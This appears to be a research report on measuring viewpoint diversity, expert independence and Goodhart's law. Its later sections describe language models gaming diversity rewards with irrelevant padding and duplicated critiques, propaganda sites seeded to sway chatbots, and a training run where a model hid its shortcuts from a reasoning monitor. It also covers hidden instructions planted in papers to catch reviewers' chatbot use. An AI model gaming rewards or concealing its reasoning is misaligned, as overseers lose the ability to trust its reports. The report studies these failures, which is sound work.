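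The 2026 edition covers the years up to 2025 and uses ratings from 2,357 experts. According to FAU's *The Autonomy of Universities in the USA Falls Far Behind Peer Group* (2026), academic freedom declined in 50 countries over the past decade and improved in nine. The autonomy of American universities, rated on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.3 in 2019 to 2.4 in 2024 and 1.7 in 2025. FAU attributes the latest fall mostly to coercion by the federal government and the earlier decline to measures by individual states.

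The index's accuracy depends on how independent its raters are. If 25 experts rate a country and the correlation between their errors is 0.3, their average rating is about as accurate as the average of three independent raters. The index reports the uncertainty in its scores, but its statistical model, like the one V-Dem uses to rate democracy, can't remove errors that all raters share.

Academic freedom is only a precondition for independent judgement. Professors in a free country may all have trained in the same few departments and hold the same mistaken theory. Some critics argue that autonomy helps universities suppress unpopular views. FAU replies that countries with more autonomous universities tend to have more freedom to research and teach. This is some evidence against the critics, but if the same experts rate both autonomy and freedom, pessimistic experts may rate both low and create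 part of the correlation.

### Who pays and who has the data

Estonian World's *Estonia ranks second in the world for academic freedom* notes that governments can put pressure on universities through money as well as law. One could measure dependence on funders by applying the HHI to research grants. Suppose a country has ten institutes that study pesticide safety. If one ministry provides 70% of their money and three foundations provide 10% each, the HHI is 5,200, equivalent to about 1.9 equal funders. This would measure how exposed the institutes are to pressure, but not whether anyone has applied it. A single ministry that funds critics generously may do less harm than ten companies that all want the same answer, even though the HHI would be higher with the ministry.

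Experts may also depend on others for data. Kim and colleagues could relate shared errors to model architecture in only one of their three datasets, the Hugging Face leaderboard, where architecture details are public. Those details weren't consistently available for the other two because many of the models are proprietary. A useful indicator would be the percentage of studies of a product that outsiders could repeat without its maker's permission.

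### AI-written peer review

Journals and conferences use peer review to get independent checks from several experts. If three reviewers paste a paper into the same chatbot, their reports may amount to little more than one independent opinion.

Estimates of how many peer reviews are AI-generated vary widely. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. *Sem-Detect* (2026) applied two detectors to reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One classified 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and the other 5%. They disagreed mainly about reviews that seemed to have been written by people and polished with AI. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) warns that sorting reviews into just "AI" and "human"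 probably understates how many reviewers had some help from AI.

The best evidence comes from another machine-learning conference, ICML 2026, which had 24,661 submissions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers who weren't allowed to use AI with reviewers who could use it to understand papers and polish their text. Three methods gave different estimates of how often reviewers broke the ban. The organisers hid instructions in the papers that made chatbots insert particular phrases, which caught about 1.5% of reviews. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI. A detector classified only 52% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37% under the looser policy. The hidden instructions missed anyone who rewrote the chatbot's output, and the detector may have flagged reviews that AI only polished,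 so the true rate is probably between 1.5% and the 48% that the detector didn't classify as human-written.

The looser policy hardly affected the outcome. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, 27.0% were successful under the ban and 26.5% under the looser policy, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. But average scores can stay the same while reviews become less independent. If AI made reviewers' errors more alike, the errors would cancel out less within each paper, and papers' average scores should spread out more. There is no sign of this, since the standard deviation of papers' average scores was slightly smaller under the looser policy (0.72 against 0.74). The test is weak, though, because many reviewers under the ban used AI anyway and some papers under the looser policy had reviewers who were banned from using it.

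Human reviewers were not very reliable at catching errors even before AI. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers planted an error in a paper and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. An AI that finds such errors could improve peer review even if it makes reviews more alike, as long as readers know that three similar reviews may represent only one independent opinion.

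### Early and late signs

A count of qualified experts would be among the last indicators to fall. If trainees in a profession of 1,000 radiologists with 30-year careers stopped learning to read scans without AI, there would still be 1,000 radiologists after ten years, but a third of them would never have learned to work unaided. If the older ones caught 90% of tumours without AI and the younger ones 60%, the average would have fallen by only one point a year, to 80%. A hospital could easily blame such a slow decline on harder cases. Testing new radiologists separately would reveal the 30-point gap in the first year.

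Results with AI would probably stay high, or rise as the software improves. They would fall only when the software failed or an unfamiliar disease appeared. By then, the people who could have taken over might have retired.

Nobody has followed a profession through a loss like this, so the order in the table is an inference.

| Indicator | When it would probably change | What else could change it |
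|---|---|---|
| AI use in peer review | As soon as reviewers adopt the tools | A different detector |
| Correlation between experts' errors | Soon after experts start relying on the same tools | A run of unpredictable events |
| University autonomy and number of funders | Before experts leave or fall silent | Raters' mood, or a new grant programme |
| New entrants' performance without AI | Within a few years | Different recruits |
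| Whole profession's performance without AI | Over decades, or sooner if experienced people lose skill | Workload and mix of cases |
| Performance with AI | When the AI fails | Better software |
| Number of qualified experts | After the skill has gone, if at all | Pay and retirement |

The indicators that change early are also the easiest to misread. A rise in AI-written reviews may mean only that reviewers want help with their English, and experts' errors may become more alike because they have all adopted a better method that fails in a few unusual cases. Experts' performance without AI is a more direct measure of independent expertise, but by the time it falls across a whole profession, few people may be left who can teach the skill.

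## How much dissent is healthy?

Experts who judge independently will sometimes disagree, and most diversity scores count this as a good sign. But if doctors never settle which of two drugs works better, some patients will keep getting the worse one. Philosophers have built simple models of scientific communities to find out when disagreement helps a group reach the truth and when it only causes delay.

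### Four researchers and a new treatment

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman imagines four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one. They already know how well the old one works, so using it again teaches them nothing about which is better. Researchers A, B, C and D put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only C and D try the new one.

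Suppose the new treatment is better, but C and D each get an unlucky result, one that has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, anyone who hears both results multiplies their odds on the new treatment by (0.4/0.6)², or 0.44. D's odds fall from 1.94 (a probability of 66%) to 0.86 (46%). The other three end up at 18%, 30% and 32%. All four now prefer the old treatment, so nobody tries the new one again and no further evidence can change their minds. The chance of two such results is 0.4², or 16%.

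If D hadn't heard about C's result, D's odds would have fallen only to 1.29, a probability of about 56%. D would have run another trial, with a 60% chance of a good result, and the others could have learned from it.

In this model, if the new treatment is worse, the people who use it keep collecting evidence against it, so the group always ends up with the old one. The danger is that the group abandons a good minority option too early.

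A diversity score doesn't distinguish a mistaken consensus on the worse treatment from a justified consensus on the better one, since the effective number of treatments falls from 2 to 1 either way. If the number stays at 2 forever, half the researchers are always using the worse treatment. Ideally, the score stays high until there is enough evidence to tell which treatment is better, and then drops.

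Zollman simulated small groups of researchers 10,000 times for each way of sharing results. Groups in which each researcher saw only two neighbours' results took longer to agree than groups in which everyone saw everything, but they were more often right, because misleading results from a run of bad luck reached fewer people at once. In a rerun on the blog jweisber, ten researchers had a 97% chance of finding the better treatment when they shared results with two neighbours, compared with 89% when they shared with everyone.

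### Where the effect disappears

Those simulations used treatments that worked 50% and 50.1% of the time. With a gap that small, the new treatment will fail more often than it succeeds in about 46% of trials with 1,000 patients. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with larger gaps. When the new treatment worked 51% of the time, limiting communication among ten researchers improved their chance of success by less than two percentage points. At 52.5% and above, limiting communication made no difference. Only about 5% of trials are misleading at 52.5%, so even a fully connected group rarely goes wrong.

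The benefit also shrank when there were more researchers or when each collected more data per round. With 100 researchers and the original tiny gap, the fully connected group succeeded 99.12% of the time and the sparse one 100%. But the fully connected group took 20 rounds on average, while the sparse one took 1,977. If each round lasted a month, that would be less than two years compared with about 165 years.

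Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse communication helps only when a question is especially hard, and that nobody knows which real communities face such questions. They also examined a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers usually choose the option that has done best so far but try the other one with a fixed probability. Sparsely connected groups did better when that probability was 5%, but fully connected groups did better when it was 35%. A community that deliberately keeps testing the less popular option may therefore be able to share everything without abandoning that option.

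History provides less support for the effect than philosophers once thought. Their favourite example was stomach ulcers. Doctors supposedly gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers after a prominent gastroenterologist, Palmer, examined 1,180 people in 1954 and found no bacteria in their stomach linings. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found the responsible bacterium only in the 1980s. But Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already abandoned the hypothesis, so his study can't have been the cause. Earlier scientists had blamed the wrong microbes, others couldn't replicate their results, and treatments that reduced stomach acid seemed to work.

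Recent models also suggest that the value of limiting communication depends on who talks to whom. In *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds*, Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 people who reasoned perfectly and shared their best evidence honestly. The group did best when people could exchange a lot of evidence and mixed freely, and worst when they could exchange a lot but mostly met people who already agreed with them, because those who started out wrong collected more and more evidence for their mistake.

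Disagreement can also persist just because people share the wrong kind of information. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) models the eighteenth-century dispute between the correct theory that burning uses oxygen and the older theory that it releases a substance called phlogiston. Eight simulated scientists observed how much gas a burning material took up, and eight observed how its mass changed. When the groups shared only what each theory predicted, the gas observers kept favouring phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. The community that shared only predictions would get the higher diversity score, even though half its members were wrong and the other half had evidence that could have corrected them.

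Reviewing the field in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) finds that in models and experiments, diversity consistently helps with hard problems but not with easy ones. The ways of preserving it, such as limiting communication or giving people strong initial opinions, also delay agreement, and some tend to split a community into hostile camps. Even on hard problems, more diversity isn't always better. In an earlier paper, quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman warns that combining sparse communication with strong initial opinions works worse than either alone, because the disagreement lasts too long.

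### Hearing it from a believer

These models concern communities that don't yet know the answer, but John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that dissent is valuable even when the accepted view is true, because people who never hear it seriously challenged forget the reasons for it and eventually what it means. He thought students must hear the opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them" and who do their utmost to defend them, rather than only from teachers who summarise and then refute them.

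In *On Liberty*, Mill describes a growing number of undisputed truths as a sign of human progress, and regrets only that people then lose the practice of defending them. Where no real opponents exist, he recommends inventing them and giving them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find.

A language model can play devil's advocate on almost any question, and a good one may argue a position better than most of its supporters. Mill seems to allow this as a fallback when the purpose is to help a student understand a settled truth. But the model would have to argue in earnest, without following every objection with a rebuttal, which is what Mill criticised teachers for doing.

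On an open question, a machine-written argument is a poorer substitute for people who believe the view. Believers can complain that an opponent has misstated their view, and Mill asks how anyone could know that an objection has been answered if the objectors can't reply. Believers also look for new evidence. In Zollman's example, D is useful because D keeps giving patients the new treatment, and an essay in favour of the treatment would add nothing to what the group knows. An AI system that designed and ran new trials would contribute much more, whether or not it believed anything. So it makes sense to count machine-written arguments separately from people who hold a view and are working on it, especially if someone might produce such arguments to raise a score.

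### Manufactured doubt

Companies also commission some human dissent. Miller recounts in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* that from the mid-1950s to the mid-2000s, tobacco companies heavily funded research and advocacy that denied that smoking causes lung cancer and that passive smoking is harmful. In *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, Biddle and Leuschner (2015) give the oil industry's attempts to cast doubt on climate science as another likely example of dissent that impedes science.

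A company can manufacture doubt without faking any results. Suppose independent scientists publish 50 studies of a product, of which 45 find harm and five don't. The effective number of positions at q = 2 is 1.2. The manufacturer then commissions 200 similar studies and publishes only the 20 that find no harm. Now 45 published studies find harm and 25 don't, so the effective number rises to 1.8. Every published study may be honest, but the number rises only because the company hid the other 180.

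Misleading evidence is easiest to produce on the hard questions where diversity is most valuable. In the treatment example, a company that wanted ten misleading trials would have to run about 22 trials if the new treatment worked 50.1% of the time, but about 190 if it worked 52.5% of the time. Limiting communication between scientists may make matters worse. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which some participants only want to sway the others, and better-connected communities did better in that model.

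News organisations can unintentionally exaggerate doubt by giving equal time to both sides of a question on which most specialists agree, a practice called false balance. If 97 of 100 specialists hold one view and three hold another, the effective number of views among them is 1.06, but a television debate with one guest from each side has an effective number of 2. Viewers who don't know the real proportions may think the specialists are evenly split.

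According to *How the structure of scientific communities could affect the public uptake of uncertain science*, several studies have found that people are slightly less likely to believe a scientific finding if they think scientists disagree about it. This is only indirect evidence about false balance, because it concerns what people think scientists believe rather than what a programme showed them. It doesn't establish how much balanced reporting has shaped opinion on climate or vaccines.

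### When does dissent harm inquiry?

If some dissent is harmful, a good measure should leave it out, but philosophers disagree about how to identify it. As Miller explains, Biddle and Leuschner treat dissent as harmful if it meets four conditions: wrongly rejecting the accepted view would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks established standards, the research protects producers from risk at the public's expense, and the producers and the public are largely different people. The tobacco companies' campaign meets all four.

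Kristen Intemann and Inmaculada de Melo-Martín object that other clear cases don't meet the conditions. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who question the safety of childhood vaccines, act against the financial interests of drug companies. Scientists also often disagree about whether someone has broken a standard, so the second condition may only restate the dispute. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, Intemann and de Melo-Martín call targeting dissent as an obstacle to public policy "both misguided and dangerous".

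A rule meant to exclude industry propaganda could easily exclude someone like Michael Siegel. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects of secondhand smoke exposure?*, Siegel describes supporting smoking bans in more than 50 cities but criticising campaigners for exaggerating some of the science. Other campaigners accused him of taking tobacco money, and he was expelled from a discussion list on tobacco policy.

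Nash's *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science* replies that leaving harmful dissent alone is also dangerous, and that targeting it is sometimes the best option. Miller proposes new tests: whether the dissent came from a politically legitimate process, whether the risks of acting on it are distributed fairly, and whether the research could have produced an unwelcome result. A study of genetically modified corn fails the last test. In an earlier experiment, nearly all the ladybirds that ate the corn had died after eight days, but the industry researcher who ran the study stopped recording after seven and declared the corn safe.

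Miller's test of fairness is hard to apply when the two sides disagree about the risks. Most doctors think that withholding HIV drugs endangers patients, while people who deny that HIV causes AIDS think the drugs endanger them. Miller proposes using the predictions of whichever side's view is more likely to be based on knowledge, but that requires judging the dispute that the test was supposed to help with.

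The test that the corn study fails is more promising. Outsiders don't have to guess at anyone's motives to check when a study stopped or whether a company hid results, and they can apply the same test to defenders of the accepted view. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* similarly argues that skewed science and effective publicity make dissent harmful, and that hidden agendas only make these two more likely.

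### Three targets

If more dissent isn't always better, we need a different target. It could be equal space for every view, space in proportion to the evidence for each view, or a minimum chance for every serious view to be heard. The debate over what causes ulcers is a useful test of these targets, because we now know which neglected view was right.

Suppose three health magazines in 1950 each published 60 articles on the cause of ulcers, with one explanation per article. Suppose also that a fair judge of the evidence at the time would have given acid 70%, stress 25% and bacteria 5%, and that the minimum coverage for a serious view is also 5%, or three articles. The table shows how many articles each magazine would have to replace to meet each target.

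| | Magazine A | Magazine B | Magazine C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on acid, stress and bacteria | 45, 15, 0 | 48, 9, 3 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Equal space | 25 | 28 | 0 |
| In proportion to evidence | 3 | 6 | 22 |
| Minimum of three articles each | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Effective number of views (q = 2) | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Magazine A never mentions bacteria, yet it scores better than B on equal space, proportion to evidence and the effective number. Only the minimum penalises A for the omission. A plain count of views would also be lower because of it, but a single article on bacteria would be enough to correct that.

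Giving each explanation equal space favours C, which would have served readers well in this case, but it favours weak explanations just as much. Equal space makes more sense when people disagree about values, since evidence alone can't settle how much liberty to give up for more equality. On political questions of this kind, Mill thought whichever view was in the minority at the time deserved the most encouragement.

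Giving views proportional space avoids false balance but repeats the judge's mistakes. Most specialists in 1950 had abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. A judge who agreed with them might have given acid 75%, stress 25% and bacteria nothing, and magazine A would then have scored perfectly.

A minimum protects against that mistake and takes little space, since B devotes only three of its 60 articles to bacteria. It works like the small fixed probability of trying the other option in Kummerfeld and Zollman's model, although publishing an article about a hypothesis doesn't test it, so a minimum share of research money would be a closer match. But a magazine with 54 articles on stress and three on each of the others would also meet the minimum, so it works best when space is otherwise proportional. And someone who reads ten of B's articles at random has only a 43% chance of seeing at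 least one about bacteria. If the aim is exposure, the minimum should apply to what each reader sees over time.

### Who decides which views are serious?

All three targets need somebody to list the views or weigh them. Suppose a fourth group blames ulcers on curses. Once listed, its view would get 15 of the 60 articles under equal space. It would get three under the minimum, and 20 such views would fill the whole magazine. Under proportional space it would get none, but only because a judge had found no evidence for it.

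Specialists know the evidence best, but they may also have dismissed a view too soon. General rules don't remove the need for judgement. In *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014) argue that the two main tests for deciding which dissenters deserve a hearing both fail. The tests are whether dissenters respond to criticism and whether they share some standards for judging theories.

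*Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* recommends that expert committees let members who disagree publish a minority report. The majority then doesn't get to decide whether a colleague's objection is serious enough to print, though somebody still chooses who sits on the committee. News sites and AI companies have no such membership, so they have to decide for themselves which objections are serious. An AI company does this whenever it trains a chatbot to treat one question as settled and another as open.

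Whoever decides could at least publish the list with reasons, and let people who are left off it appeal to someone other than the original judges. In the ulcer case, an appeal could have cited Freedberg and Barron, who had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients before Palmer's study and had warned that the staining method Palmer went on to use was unsuitable. Their study was small and inconclusive, so it wouldn't have justified equal space, but it was a good reason to keep looking.

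## What happens when a system is rewarded for its diversity score?

Suppose a regulator ordered magazine A, which never mentioned bacteria, to publish three articles on the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. The editor could commission them from Freedberg and Barron, but could also meet the target more cheaply with three one-paragraph articles saying that a few doctors still believe the theory.

Researchers designed most of the measures in this report to describe newspapers, recommenders and chatbots whose makers weren't trying to score well on them. But an AI company could build almost any of these scores into a model's training, and a regulator could require a minimum score. The economist Charles Goodhart first stated Goodhart's law in 1975, when he wrote about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it".

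### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that people usually lump together.

The first form, regressional Goodhart, requires only an imprecise measure. Suppose a company trains many versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the highest effective number of claims. The true number averages 1,000 across versions, with a standard deviation of 100, and sorting errors add noise with the same standard deviation. A version that scores 1,300 will have a true number of about 1,150 on average, because half of its lead comes from errors that raised its score. The chatbot is still better than average, but by less than its score indicates. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest form to overcome, since anyone who knows the size of the noise can correct for it.

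Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a score beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Among the lists that ordinary recommenders produce, a higher intra-list distance (ILD) probably means more variety. But a list with the maximum ILD can consist of duplicates from the two ends of the scale. Tests on ordinary lists would not reveal this, so extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate.

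A measure can also rise and fall with a goal without either causing the other. A big city has many media owners and many opinions because it has many people, so across cities the number of owners is a fair guide to the number of opinions. If a regulator makes a small-town chain sell its ten stations to ten buyers, the number of owners rises from one to ten, but residents hear no new opinions if all the buyers keep the same syndicated programmes. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart, because the regulator's action breaks the link between the measure and the goal.

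Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. The best-known example is a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India, where British officials paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, if a government subsidized every independent newspaper, publishers might split their newsrooms into five titles each to collect more subsidies.

The mechanism matters because a more precise measure helps against regressional Goodhart but does little to stop a publisher who is cheating. The size of the possible errors matters too. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the score higher becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure is very wrong. If errors are always modest,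 the top scores still go mostly to good candidates, but if a few are enormous, the top scores may be almost entirely the result of error. Diversity measures that count claims are probably at risk of the strong form, since a question may have only five serious positions but a text can contain any number of reworded claims.

### Reward over-optimisation

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The program is often a reward model, a second AI model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Its score is a proxy for people's preferences, and training can optimize for that score much more intensely than any newspaper editor could.

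*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao and colleagues, measured what happens next. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for people, and the researchers trained language models against a less accurate proxy. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept improving. It roughly followed

R = d(α − β · log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model's outputs and the original model's, so it measures how far training has moved the model. α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it. With natural logarithms, the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. If the formula still holds there, people would be better off with the original model beyond that point.

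*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model, and showed that the formula fits them too. Correcting for answer length, since longer answers easily please a judge, didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) still described accurate laws for the effect as an eventual goal. A developer who adds a diversity score to training therefore can't reliably calculate in advance where to stop.

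Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, so their curves might not apply to stronger models.

### Models rewarded for variety

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, and several research groups now add a reward for diversity to counteract this. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained one model for quality alone, one for quality plus the average distance between answers (the same idea as ILD), and one for quality plus a score that penalises near-duplicates. They then asked the models to recommend a city to visit and give a reason, and collected 100 answers from each.

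| Reward | Cities recommended | Effective number of cities (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.1 |
| Quality and average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 2.6 |
| Quality and a penalty for near-duplicates | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 3.4 |

Rewarding average distance increased variety, but 85 of the 100 answers named one of two cities, much as the formula would predict. Both cities are in the southern United States, so many travellers wouldn't think of them as opposites. The distances came from a program that compares texts, so they may reflect the reasons given as much as the cities named.

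Chen and colleagues also varied the weight given to diversity when models followed general instructions. A moderate increase raised the share of distinct words across ten answers from 28% to 37%, and quality rose slightly, from 6.56 to 6.72 on the reward model's scale. A further increase raised the share to 57% but lowered quality to 3.44, so choosing by diversity score alone would have selected the lowest-quality version of the three.

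The clearest exploit appeared in school-level maths problems. When the model was rewarded for both a correct final answer and diversity, it learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text, which increased the diversity reward. For example, after correctly working out that a girl called Gretchen had 110 coins, it went on to an unrelated puzzle about the powers of five.

The researchers then tried reducing the diversity reward for text that didn't resemble the question, but the model found a way around this. After calculating how many hours Bobby spends on lunches and breaks, it made up a similar problem about how long he walks his dog. The padding disappeared when a reward model judged the whole response instead of just the final answer. The maths model had only about 1.5 billion parameters, so a system doesn't need to be very capable to exploit a diversity reward.

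*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) offers an explanation. On a hard problem, a model rarely earns the reward for being right but can earn the reward for being different on almost every attempt. If the same applies to public questions, the incentive to favor being different over being right would be strongest on the difficult ones, where Zollman's models suggest that real diversity is most valuable.

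Models have also exploited rewards that resemble a count of claims. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques like human ones. At first, the reward depended on how many of the human criticisms the model's list included. The model then listed far too many criticisms, which raised its training reward but worsened its performance on other tests. The researchers switched to measures that also penalised surplus criticisms. After long training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its reward rose again while its judgements got worse.

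People who read a few answers would notice these repetitions, but automatic judges may not. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), an existing method that rewards a model for writing stories that meet a list of criteria raised the model's repetition score from 11.5 to 13.6. The trained model also inserted stray non-English characters and symbols into its stories. The paper's own method lowered the repetition score to 7.5, so training for quality doesn't have to make text more repetitive.

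Some other warnings are still predictions. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) says that a reward for diversity alone can be exploited with irrelevant, malformed, wordy or superficially different answers. It uses separate penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and formatting errors, which suggests that its designers expected several loopholes.

### The cheapest way to raise each score

None of these experiments rewarded a model for the political or scientific positions it presented. But the measures described in earlier sections have similar loopholes, and a system rewarded for its score would probably find the one that is easiest to exploit. The last column of the table separates what researchers have seen from what seems likely.

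| Measure | Cheap way to raise it | Visible trace | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of outlets, or HHI by outlet | Publish the same material under many names | Matching text, shared owners or shared technical accounts | Such networks exist; using them to raise a plurality score is inferred |
| Representation of opinions | Add a token or weak version of the opposing view | Short, unsourced arguments that supporters of the view would disown | Inferred |
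| ILD | Choose items from the extremes | Near-duplicates, with little in between | Observed for films, magazines and cities; inferred for opinions |
| Distance between whole answers | Add irrelevant text | Passages unrelated to the question | Observed in maths problems |
| Effective number of claims | Reword claims or add details | Long answers that make few separate points | Observed for critiques; inferred for this measure |
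| Coverage of a pool of articles | Show each dissenting article to one person | A very uneven audience | Inferred |
| Number of independent experts | Appoint experts who all rely on one AI model | Similar wording and the same mistakes | Shared reliance observed in peer review; doing it for a score is inferred |

Rewording could be especially effective against Wright and colleagues' mutual entailment test, because adding a detail to a claim creates a new one. For example, a sentence about a reactor's closure might have ten optional details, such as the month and the chief engineer's name, which would give it 2^10, or 1,024, possible versions, no two of them equivalent. Twelve details give 4,096 versions, more than the effective number of claims that web search averaged per topic. The researchers' program first splits answers into individual claims, which would break up many of these sentences,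 but they built it to describe existing models, not to withstand a model trained to score well on it.

Token dissent is harder to detect by counting. Suppose a chatbot must devote a fifth of each answer about a sugar tax to opponents' arguments. It could explain that the tax takes a larger share of poor families' income than of rich families', or it could say that some people just like fizzy drinks. Either would meet the requirement, and software that sorts sentences into "for" and "against" would score them equally. If the chatbot is also rewarded when users find its answers clear and convincing, the weak argument may score higher overall because it doesn't challenge the main argument. Mill's test, whether the people who hold a view would recognise it, would reveal the problem, but no automatic measure in this report applies it.

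Measures of supply can be gamed more simply. A site with ten million users and 1,000 dissenting articles could show each article to a different person and reach full coverage, even though 99.99% of its users saw no dissent. If a regulator counted only published articles, the site wouldn't need to show them to anyone. Calculating the Gini coefficient could reveal the uneven audience.

Experts can also appear more independent than they are. A government might appoint twelve experts from twelve institutions to advise it on a new drug. If they all rely on the same AI model and their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.8, the effective number of experts is 12/9.8, or about 1.2. The experts may not know that they all rely on the same model. Banning AI doesn't guarantee independence either, since some reviewers at the ICML conference used it despite a ban.

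### Websites written for chatbots

Cloned outlets are the exploit with the clearest real-world counterpart, although the people who run real ones want to spread propaganda, not raise a diversity score. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), NewsGuard, an organisation that monitors misinformation, reported in early 2025 that the Russian network Pravda was filling the internet with the Kremlin's claims so that language models would repeat them. People now call this "LLM grooming".

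The same article describes a study by the British think tank Demos, which examined 3,000 answers from five AI models. The questions were about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without naming their source, and only 52% rebutted them. One model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were mining cryptocurrency at state power stations, citing the Foundation. Demos also warns that chatbots searching the web may retrieve false material from websites that look credible.

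The problem is worst on subjects nobody else has written about. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. GDI picked topics where it expected problems, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably much lower. Not all "contested" claims are false, either. GDI also accepts that a chatbot may reasonably cite such a site if it names the source and gives context.

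A smaller test in Armenia suggests that chatbots may repeat a false story after it has been debunked. In March 2026, fake videos showed foreign rock stars criticising the Armenian prime minister. For *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan asked four chatbots, in three languages, whether internationally known artists had criticised the prime minister. The chatbots said yes in 11 of 24 answers, months after fact-checkers had exposed the videos. Claude named the singer Serj Tankian, but the journalists found no such criticism by him. The test is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because it covered only 24 answers and there is no proof that the videos caused the chatbots to say yes.

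These networks can make a chatbot's sources look more diverse than they are. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 links, ten to each of ten established outlets, for an HHI of 1,000. It then adds 50 more, one to each of 50 websites that belong to a single network. If links are counted by website, the HHI falls to 467 and the effective number of sources rises from 10 to about 21. If they are counted by owner, the HHI rises to 1,556 and the effective number falls to about 6. A company that rewarded its chatbot for citing many websites would encourage it to cite the network, especially on subjects where few other sites exist. No study has reported a company doing this. But the owners of these sites are often hard to identify, so the misleading figure by website would be much easier to calculate than the correct figure by owner.

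### Penalising visible traces

Many of the exploits in the table leave traces that a developer might penalise during training. For example, a chatbot could lose points whenever it dismissed an opposing view in one sentence. This can go wrong, as a training run at Google shows.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended, had accidentally affected the reasoning a model wrote before answering. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analysed a small run that wasn't part of any production model. The report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that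 the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% is a fair estimate of the increase in shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would still have shown a large improvement. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less.

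The experiment did not involve viewpoints, so applying its result to them is an inference. But a chatbot that loses points for writing "there is no serious debate about this" could stop using the phrase and still leave out the debate. Its answers would be as narrow as before, and the auditor could no longer use the phrase to spot the omission.

### Recognising a test

Auditors could test which positions a model presents, regardless of how it words them. This works only if the model answers test questions the same way it answers users' questions.

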